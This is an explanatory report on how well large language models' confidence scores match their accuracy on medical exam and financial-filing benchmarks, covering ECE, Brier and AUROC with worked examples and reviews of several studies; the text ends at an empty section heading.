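# Why AI confidence scores are reliable on some medical and financial question sets and not on others

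## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated, and what do these benchmarks ask?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give each answer a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. The scores are calibrated when they match the share of answers that are right, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, about 60% of those with a score of 0.6, and so on. People hold weather forecasts to the same standard, since it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain.

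With calibrated scores, staff at a clinic or an investment firm could accept the answers above some threshold, check the rest by hand, and know in advance roughly how many errors they were letting through. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe this sort of use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they write that an automated diagnosis system should hand over to doctors when its confidence is low. If answers at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, staff will let through more errors than they expect without noticing, because the wrong answers have the same high score as the right ones.

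Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. The probability runs over a whole population of questions, which is easy to overlook. So calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions, and nothing in the definition guarantees that it survives a change of set. A model that puts 0.9 on everything is perfectly calibrated where it gets 90% right, and 30 points too confident where it gets 60% right.

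Researchers measure calibration on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The medical benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, and the financial benchmarks consist of numerical questions about company filings. The same model can be well calibrated on one kind and badly on the other.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) contrasted it with probabilities read from inside the model and noted that it works for any model that outputs language. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two on three general question sets and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated for the chatbots of that time. Experimenters choose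 the scale. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and converted a rating $c$ to $(c-1)/9$, so a 9 became 0.89 and a 1 became 0.

Token probability is the probability a language model computes for each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, as it writes. When a question has lettered options, the whole answer is one token, so that token's probability can be used as the model's confidence in the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used this format and found that the largest models it tested assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options.

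A number such as 12.5 usually takes several tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it. If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Products shrink as answers get longer, so some researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Neither figure is obviously the chance that the answer is right. Both also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) changed the prompt and got different token scores for an identical answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

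Self-consistency ignores what the model reports about itself and looks at whether it repeats itself. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed running a model several times on one question, mainly to raise accuracy, and observed that the runs also give an estimate of uncertainty. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, applied the idea to financial questions. The model first produces one answer $a_0$, the one a user would see. It then answers the same question eight more times with some randomness switched on, and the score is the share of those answers that match the first:

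$$c = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{match}(a_i, a_0).$$

This score can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth, and it requires eight extra runs. In another version, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the share of five runs that agreed with the majority on a yes-or-no verdict. That share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and 89.5% of their scores were exactly 1.

Not all three approaches are available for every model. Some companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text. For these models, *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists two basic approaches: comparing repeated answers and asking the model to assess itself.

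### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence score (ten bins of equal width is common), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

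Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero, which means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 70% confidence. It gets 51 of the first group right, an accuracy of 85%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gets 28 of the second group right, an accuracy of 70%, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

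The ECE is only 0.06, but all of the error comes from the answers given 95% confidence, which users would be most inclined to trust. Nine of those 60 answers are wrong, compared with the three expected at that confidence level. If the threshold for "confident" is 0.9, these nine count as confidently wrong. The threshold differs between studies, and Wang counts an answer as confident only when all eight repeats agree with it.

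A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence to show where the two differ. Perfect calibration follows the diagonal, overconfidence falls below it and underconfidence rises above it. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.70, 0.70), and one below it, at (0.95, 0.85). As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. This is a real drawback with language models, because their scores tend to be high, which leaves few answers behind the points on the left. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled the stated confidence and token probabilities of seven models on a school-grading task, 86% of the scores were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2.

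ECE can miss miscalibration because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a test has equal numbers of cardiology and dermatology questions, and a model gives 90% confidence to every answer. If it gets 100% of the cardiology questions and 80% of the dermatology questions right, its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 10 percentage points too low in cardiology and 10 too high in dermatology.

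The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and the 100 answers above score 0.1665. To see what goes into that figure, take a group of answers whose true rate of being right is $q$ and whose score is $p$. The expected Brier score of the group is

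$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the calibration gap, squared. The second depends only on the share of correct answers in the group. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when they are all right or all wrong. In the example, the first term contributes 0.006 and the second 0.1605, so nearly all of the Brier score comes from right and wrong answers sharing the same confidence score rather than from miscalibration. A higher Brier score on a financial benchmark than on a medical one is therefore not by itself evidence of worse calibration, because the model may just get more of the financial questions wrong.

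### Ranking is a separate property

A user who wants to decide which answers to check needs the wrong ones to have lower confidence scores than the right ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

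In the example, the 79 right answers and 21 wrong ones make 1,659 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 612 pairs (51 right answers at 95% against 12 wrong ones at 70%) and the same score in 795. Counting each tie as half gives (612 + 397.5)/1,659, or 0.61. So although the model's ECE is only 0.06, it is not very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

In an extreme case, ECE and AUROC can rank two models in opposite order. Suppose one model attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so its scores can't help anyone choose which answers to check. A second model is also right 70% of the time, but attaches 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, while its ECE is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, which is very poor. Anyone who noticed the pattern could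 relabel 60% as "right" and 50% as "wrong" and identify every error. Relabelling can't separate the first model's right and wrong answers, because they all have the same score. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, is a more restrained correction of the same kind. The second model also has the better Brier score, at 0.187 against 0.21 (lower is better).

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In early trials, tuning these programs only for AUROC, which measures ranking, often left them very poorly calibrated. The paper therefore treats a score as reliable only if it does well on both ranking and calibration. That seems right for any use with a threshold, because ranking determines how well a threshold can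 separate correct answers from wrong ones, while calibration determines whether answers scored at 0.9, for example, are correct about 90% of the time.

### Four sets of questions

MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected them from real and mock exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and calibration studies in English generally use the American part. When Jin and colleagues looked at 100 of its questions, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a mechanism or the like. An invented item of this kind:

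> A 34-year-old woman reports six weeks of palpitations, heat intolerance and weight loss despite a good appetite. Her pulse is 112 per minute, her thyroid gland is diffusely enlarged and her eyes protrude. Antibodies against which of the following most likely explain her condition? (A) Thyroid peroxidase (B) The thyrotropin receptor (C) The acetylcholine receptor (D) Double-stranded DNA

The answer is B. This requires two inferences, from the symptoms to Graves' disease and from the disease to its cause. Real questions are longer, averaging about 117 tokens. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each American question to leave four, although a five-option version also circulates. Following earlier work, *Better, Faster* (2026) uses the 1,273 four-option test questions.

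*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, and its questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens. They cover 21 subjects and come from the entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India and from practice tests for those exams. An invented example is "Which nerve is most often injured in a fracture of the humeral shaft? (A) Median (B) Ulnar (C) Radial (D) Axillary." The answer is C, and a student needs only recall to get it. Other questions require reasoning, and *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, lists diagnosis, comparison of options and arithmetic among the kinds in the set. The training questions come from practice tests, while the development and test questions come from real exams and exclude near-duplicates of training questions. The test answers are not public, so many studies report results on the development set.

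Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) built *FinQA* by hiring eleven finance professionals to write questions about pages from S&P 500 companies' earnings reports, along with the calculation that answers each question. The model receives the page's text and table. In an invented example, the table lists operating expenses of $480 million for 2017 and $540 million for 2018 among several other rows, and the question is "By what percentage did operating expenses grow from 2017 to 2018?" The calculation subtracts 480 from 540 and divides the result by 480, which gives 0.125, or 12.5%.

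FinQA is only partly a test of multi-step calculation, though people often describe it as one. Chen and colleagues found that 59% of the questions need one operation, 33% need two and 8% need three or more. Models must also find the right figures in an input that averages nearly 690 tokens.

TAT-QA also pairs tables with text from financial reports, but its questions are shorter and many need no calculation. For *TAT-QA*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) asked finance students to write questions that people without much financial knowledge could answer. In an invented example, a table of revenue "in millions" lists licence fees of 38.7 for 2018 and 41.2 for 2019. To answer "What was the revenue from licence fees in 2019?", the model copies a cell. To answer "How much did licence revenue change from 2018 to 2019?", it subtracts to get 2.5 million. Of the 16,552 questions, 6,964 require arithmetic,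 9,211 require copying one or more pieces of the text or table, and the few that remain require counting.

| Set | Questions | Training / development / test | Form of the answer | Right by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 12,723 | 10,178 / 1,272 / 1,273 | One of four options | 25% |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | 182,822 / 4,183 / 6,150 | One of four options | 25% |
| FinQA | 8,281 | 6,251 / 883 / 1,147 | Almost always a number | Near 0% |
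| TAT-QA | 16,552 | 13,215 / 1,668 / 1,669 | A number or copied text | Near 0% |

Calibration studies do not always use these parts as their makers intended. Wang needed many examples of errors and so tested on FinQA's training part. Wang also cut a TAT-QA part from 1,668 questions to the 1,138 whose answer is a bare number, dropping those with answers in words.

### What differs besides the subject

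Medical and financial benchmarks such as MedQA and FinQA differ in at least five ways besides subject. A gap in calibration between them could therefore come from the difference between exam questions and spreadsheet work just as easily as from the difference between medicine and finance.

One difference between the question sets is the form of the answer. A medical question offers four options and the model picks a letter, while most financial questions require the model to produce a number, with no list of options to check it against.

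Random guessing on four-option medical questions gets a quarter of them right on average. A model's confidence in its top answer also has a minimum. If the probabilities of the four options add up to 1, the largest cannot be below 0.25. Questions that require a number instead of a choice set no such minimum for accuracy or confidence.

The benchmarks also differ in where the model gets its information. Researchers usually run the medical sets without giving the model a textbook, so it has to recall what it learned in training. FinQA and TAT-QA provide the evidence with the question. The difference is not absolute, because a MedQA case includes the facts about the patient, and the model needs to know what gross margin is to answer a question about it.

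The number of steps needed to answer a question also varies within both medicine and finance. Many MedMCQA questions require recalling a single fact, while most MedQA cases require more than one inference. Most FinQA questions require only one operation, but many require several.

The last difference is the grading rule, which determines which answers count as right in every formula above. A letter either matches the key or doesn't, but a number can differ from the key in its units, rounding or sign. Zhu and colleagues required the number and its scale (thousand, million, percent) to match the key exactly and counted a wrong sign as an error. Chen and colleagues scored the result of the calculation and, separately, whether the calculation was equivalent to the expert's. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had another language model judge open-ended answers. Wang accepted any number within 2% of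 the key, either as given or after being multiplied by 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001.

In the invented FinQA item, where the answer key is 0.125, Wang's rule accepts 12.5 (a percentage where the key has a decimal) and 12.7 (off by 1.6%), and rejects 12.8 (off by 2.4%) and −12.5. Between 58% and 61% of the FinQA answers that Wang graded as correct matched the key only after a conversion of scale, nearly always because the model had answered in percent and the key was a decimal fraction. A grader that didn't allow for scale would have marked these answers wrong, and the same confidence scores would have looked far too high. Self-consistency also needs the rule, because counting how often the runs agree requires deciding whether 12.5% and 0.125 are the same answer.

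## How well calibrated are models on medical exam questions?

On medical exam questions, the confidence that large commercial models state differs from their accuracy by roughly 6 to 13 percentage points on average. For small models from 2024, the gap is 20 to 40 points. Most of the error is overconfidence, although one study found several strong models underconfident, probably because of the method used to ask for their confidence. The evidence is limited. People often test language models on medicine, but *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found calibration results in only a minority of studies.

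### Six models in twenty specialties

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 drawn at random from each of 20 specialties. Each model first answered in the role of an experienced physician, giving an explanation and the letter of its choice. A second prompt showed it the question and its own answer and asked for a score from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). The wording is a little odd because it asks the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where a high number means certainty. Models can't have misread it often, though, or the calibration errors would be far larger.

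Boie and colleagues computed accuracy and ECE for each of the 20 specialties, then averaged the results. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the ECE each model would have had if its confidence had been 100% on every answer, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
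| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration. Its ECE would have been about the same if it had claimed certainty every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had roughly half the ECE that strategy would give. GPT-5-nano has nearly the same ECE as Gemini 2.5 but makes many more mistakes, so it must have expressed a fair amount of doubt, and its average confidence can't have been above 94%. The 0.003 gap in ECE between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter, because the standard deviation of GPT-5's ECE across specialties is 0.030.

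Boie and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten answers is confidently wrong. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 60% right has an ECE of 0.10 but no high-confidence answers. A model can also have an ECE of 0 and still be confidently wrong on one in ten answers, if it gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 90% right.

### How much do specialties differ?

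Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine (roughly, public health). Accuracy was highest for skin and lowest for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more dermatology, and that the right answer in preventive medicine may be more open to dispute. They tested neither idea and did not assess how hard the questions were. If a model states about 95% confidence in every specialty, its ECE will be higher where its accuracy is lower, so the threefold difference in ECE could simply reflect differences in question difficulty.

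There is also a statistical problem with computing ECE on 100 questions. Because ECE ignores the direction of each bin's gap, a lucky bin and an unlucky bin both add to the error and never cancel. For a perfectly calibrated model, the gap to expect from chance alone in a bin of $n$ answers with confidence $p$ is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, 50 of them at 95% confidence, 30 at 85% and 20 at 75%. On average it gets 88% right, much like the models in the table. It should get 15 of the 20 answers at 75% right, but it will often get 13 or 17, and ECE counts either result as miscalibration. Over many such samples its ECE averages 0.044, although its true ECE is 0. With 2,000 questions in the same proportions, the average falls to about 0.010.

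The ECE of 0.041 for skin is about what a perfectly calibrated model could get. The floor depends on how the confidence scores are spread out (it would be nearer 0.017 if all 100 answers had 95% confidence), but it isn't zero. Averaging over 20 specialties or six models doesn't remove it, because averaging reduces random variation but not the upward bias. Pooling all 2,000 answers before computing ECE would remove most of it, but could let overconfidence in one specialty cancel underconfidence in another.

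Expected calibration error (ECE) tends to come out too high when it is calculated from few answers. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 answers each, and the usual ECE calculation systematically gave large errors. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a model is overconfident in every bin, chance makes some gaps between confidence and accuracy larger and others smaller, and the average comes out about right. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives an example of a language model on a 771-item pronoun test. Its average ECE was 0.263 on random subsets of 50 items, 0.252 on subsets of 100 and 0.240 on subsets of 500. The inflation at 100 items is only about 0.01 because the model was badly calibrated.

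By that reasoning, sampling noise should inflate the ECE for skin more than the ECE for social and preventive medicine. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports that the bias grows as accuracy falls from 100% towards 50%, which would make it larger for harder specialties. Neither effect seems large enough to produce an ECE of 0.141 from a well-calibrated model with accuracy in this range, so the overconfidence in social and preventive medicine is probably real. The order of the specialties in between is much less reliable, especially since all six models answered the same 100 questions in each specialty, and an unusual set of questions would shift all six results together.

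*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better estimator that uses no bins. It fits a correction to the model's scores on part of the data and measures how much the correction improves the scores on the rest. No fitted correction can improve them more than the best possible one, so on average the estimate falls at or below the true error. A study with small samples could report this estimate alongside the ordinary ECE to roughly bracket the true error.

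*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) also compared specialties, using 145 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA for each of six common specialties and a separate exam set for five less common ones. It mainly used semantic entropy, a method related to self-consistency. A model answers each question ten times, and the more its answers vary, the lower its confidence. GPT-4.1 got 89% of the questions right in cardiology and 90% in gastroenterology, but the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. With only about 15 wrong answers in each specialty, that difference could well be chance.

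The comparison of question types gives a better reason to doubt that difficulty fully explains calibration. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Llama 3, answered them most accurately, but its confidence scores were the worst calibrated and the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% of questions right and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B's scores were better calibrated.

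Testoni and Calixto's calibration figures for GPT-4.1 are harder to accept. The model answered 31% of speech-language pathology questions correctly, and its confidence scores ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. Its Brier score therefore can't be much below 0.21, so the average of its ECE and Brier score should be roughly 0.1 or more, but the published average is 0.016.

### Stated confidence against token probability

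*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the American part of MedQA. The researchers prompted each model to give an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a fixed reply of two short sentences, with no room for reasoning. They also recorded the token probability of the letter. They had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities at the time.

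The models' stated confidence stayed high whether or not the answer was right, and it was nearly always a multiple of five. The median ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probabilities were also high, but they dropped more often when the model was wrong, and their AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

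In practice, token probabilities were much better than stated confidence for finding GPT-4o's errors. The model got 89% of the questions right and about 277 wrong. For each kind of score, Bentegeac and colleagues picked the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Going by their rates, someone who checked every answer below the token-probability threshold would have read about 710 answers and found about 240 of the errors. With stated confidence, they would have read about 970 answers and found about 205. Both results slightly overstate how well the scores work, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to test them.

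The Brier scores mostly reflect accuracy rather than calibration. For stated confidence, they ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini, and for token probability, from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2-9b, a small Google model. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time. It would have scored 0.098 by giving 89% confidence on every answer, so its stated confidence did no better than a constant. Phi-3-Mini was right 56.5% of the time. Its score of 0.42 is close to the 0.435 it would have received by claiming 100% confidence on every answer, and well above the 0.246 it would have received by claiming 56.5%.

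To measure calibration alone, Bentegeac and colleagues used the adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers. The error was below 0.10 for GPT-4o, between 0.20 and 0.25 for Phi-3-Medium and Llama 3.1-8b, above 0.30 for GPT-3.5 and above 0.40 for Phi-3-Mini. Token probability usually did better on this measure too, but some of the larger models had lower error with stated confidence, so for those models the reason to prefer token probability is its better ranking.

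The pattern held on MedMCQA and on Chinese and French exams, except that the AUROC of Phi-3-Mini's token probability fell to 0.56 on questions from mainland China. Results were also similar for MedQA questions from the basic-science and clinical parts of the licensing exam.

### Dividing confidence among the options

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) is the study that found underconfidence. It tested 12 models on 1,965 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. These were 655 original questions and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Each model had to divide 100% among the four options instead of giving one number.

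Omar and colleagues did not compute ECE, but they report average confidence and accuracy, and ECE is at least the difference between the two. Mixtral-8×7B averaged 84% confidence with 51% accuracy, so its ECE was at least 0.33. GPT-3.5 was about as bad, and the version of Gemini they tested was overconfident by 27 points. The strongest models were slightly underconfident. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both had 74% accuracy, with average confidence of 70% and 63%, respectively.

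None of the 12 models had much higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Across all 12, confidence averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The largest difference was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, and Qwen2-7B had higher confidence on its wrong answers. Qwen2-72B's average confidence (57.7%) nearly matched its accuracy (57.8%), but its confidence was only two points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

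Exam questions mix recall with reasoning, so a model could be overconfident in its reasoning rather than its knowledge. In *Fact or Guesswork*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed most of the reasoning. They took single facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and their relations, and turned them into true-or-false statements, such as that a certain tablet contains a certain ingredient. For each true statement, they made three false ones by swapping in another item of the same type.

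A model that answered "false" every time would get 75% on this test. The GPT models averaged 83% and the Claude 3 models 77%, while the small Llama 3, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models averaged 59% to 70%. Li and colleagues drew reliability diagrams instead of computing ECE. The curves for small general models mostly crossed back and forth over the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The curve for MeLLaMA-13B, a model trained on medical text, stayed close to the diagonal at confidence levels above 0.5, but another medical model, Meditron-7B, was overconfident through most of the middle range. So even on single facts, small models' confidence was unreliable. We can't tell from this test whether the same is true of large recent models.

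### Why the figures don't line up

GPT-4o appears in the studies by Boie, Bentegeac and Omar and their colleagues, and it looks like a different model in each.

| | MedMCQA | MedQA | Licensing exams in five specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 2,522 | 655, each in three wordings |
| How it gave its confidence | Rated its own answer in a second prompt | Wrote a letter and then a number in a single reply | Divided 100% among four options |
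| Accuracy | 85.7% | 89% | 73.8% |
| Calibration | ECE 0.127 | Adaptive calibration error below 0.10 | Average confidence 11 points below accuracy |

The columns differ in questions, prompt and measure, and possibly in the version of GPT-4o. The prompt seems the most likely reason for the underconfidence in the last column. A model that has to divide 100% among four options will tend to give some to the options it doesn't choose, while a model that rates a finished answer can easily write 95. The three studies can't confirm this, because none of them used two of these prompts on the same questions. Still, a difference of five or ten points between a medical study and a financial one could come from the prompt alone.

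Small and older models are overconfident by a wide margin on nearly every exam and with every prompt, and *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found the same for two open-weight models in both languages. Among strong models, the most accurate is often not the best calibrated. Stated confidence is also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, possibly even in models with a low ECE. GPT-5 did well in the test by Boie and colleagues, but *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found a correlation of −0.09 between ChatGPT-5's confidence and its accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These two results are compatible, because a model that is right nine times in ten and always about 90% confident would produce both.

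### Newer models and scores near the ceiling

All the models in these exam studies now have successors, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama 3, Phi-3, Gemma 2, Claude 3 and Qwen2 models are several generations old. The figures for small models from 2024 are useful mainly as history.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on subjects other than medicine. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores among 15 models, both 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence on every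 question would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o's stated confidence on MedQA did not beat a constant equal to its accuracy.

The questions may explain part of the improvement, since it is easier to recognise that a kiosk's colour can't be known than to notice a misremembered drug interaction. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, a change from the exam studies. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation, scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Results outside exams are mixed too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 on diagnosing mouth diseases, and *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports an ECE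 of about 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ultrasound cases.

As accuracy on medical exams approaches 100%, ECE becomes less useful. A model that gets 95% right can't be more than 5 points overconfident on average. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that at high accuracy, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. A lower ECE in a newer generation of models may therefore mean only that they make fewer mistakes.

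Even when a model gets 95% of questions right, its confidence scores can be useful if they show where the remaining mistakes are. Imagine two models that each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. One gives every answer 95% confidence. The other gives 60% confidence to 100 answers, 60 of them right, and 99% to the other 900, 890 of them right. Both have an ECE of practically zero. A doctor with time to check 100 answers would find about five of the first model's 50 errors, because the scores are all the same and the doctor has to pick answers at random. If the doctor instead checked the second model's 100 answers at 60%, they would find 40 of its 50 errors.

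To tell such models apart, researchers have to report AUROC or the error rate among the most confident answers, and both require a sample with enough errors. A model with 95% accuracy is marked wrong on about five of 100 questions in one specialty, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. On the whole MedQA test set of 1,273 questions, it is marked wrong on about 64.

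## How well calibrated are models on financial calculations?

On questions about company filings, small models often give the same wrong number run after run. When a model repeated its FinQA answer in all eight further runs, Wang found that the answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. The equivalent figure for TAT-QA works out to 9% or less. Very few studies report calibration on either set for the large commercial models that did fairly well on medical exams, so most of the financial evidence comes from weaker models.

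### Unanimous and wrong

Wang tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are small by current standards, with 8 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each question, the model read a page from a filing, reasoned step by step and gave a number as its answer. Wang switched off Qwen3-8B's separate reasoning mode to keep the three models comparable. Wang used the 1,138 TAT-QA questions and about 6,100 from FinQA, after dropping FinQA questions with very long pages.

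In the table below, confident answers are the unanimous ones and unsure answers are the rest. The first four columns are shares of all FinQA answers. The last is the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the unrounded counts.

| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Wrong among confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 23% |
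| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 15% |

Qwen3-8B gave unanimous answers on 82% of the questions (the rounded shares in the table add up to 83%), and on 19% of all questions its unanimous answer was wrong. A self-consistency score of 1 should mean that the answer is always right, but this model's answers with that score were right about 77% of the time.

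Wang did not compute ECE, but the table sets a lower limit on it. With ten bins of equal width, the top bin contains only the unanimous answers, because the next possible score is 7/8, or 0.875. For Qwen3-8B that bin contributes

$$0.82 \times (1 - 0.77) = 0.19,$$

which is simply the share of all answers that were confident and wrong. The other bins can only add to this. By the same reasoning, ECE is at least 0.14 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B.

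Llama-3.1-8B was the least accurate of the three, at 60% against 70% for Qwen3-8B, but it was unanimous on only about 36% of the questions. Its self-consistency was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC on FinQA of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. About 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors were unanimous, compared with 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's, and no threshold on agreement could have caught those errors. But staff who accepted only unanimous answers from Llama-3.1-8B would have to check nearly two-thirds of its output, and almost half of the answers they checked would be right.

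All three models were more accurate on TAT-QA, and only 4% to 7% of all their answers on it were confident and wrong. Wang doesn't give the full table for TAT-QA, but if accuracy was at least as high as on FinQA, the published counts imply that no more than about 9% of any model's unanimous answers were wrong. Both sets consist of questions about company reports, so the subject can't explain a difference this large. TAT-QA questions are shorter, and more of them only require finding a figure.

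### Percentages, decimals and the grading rule

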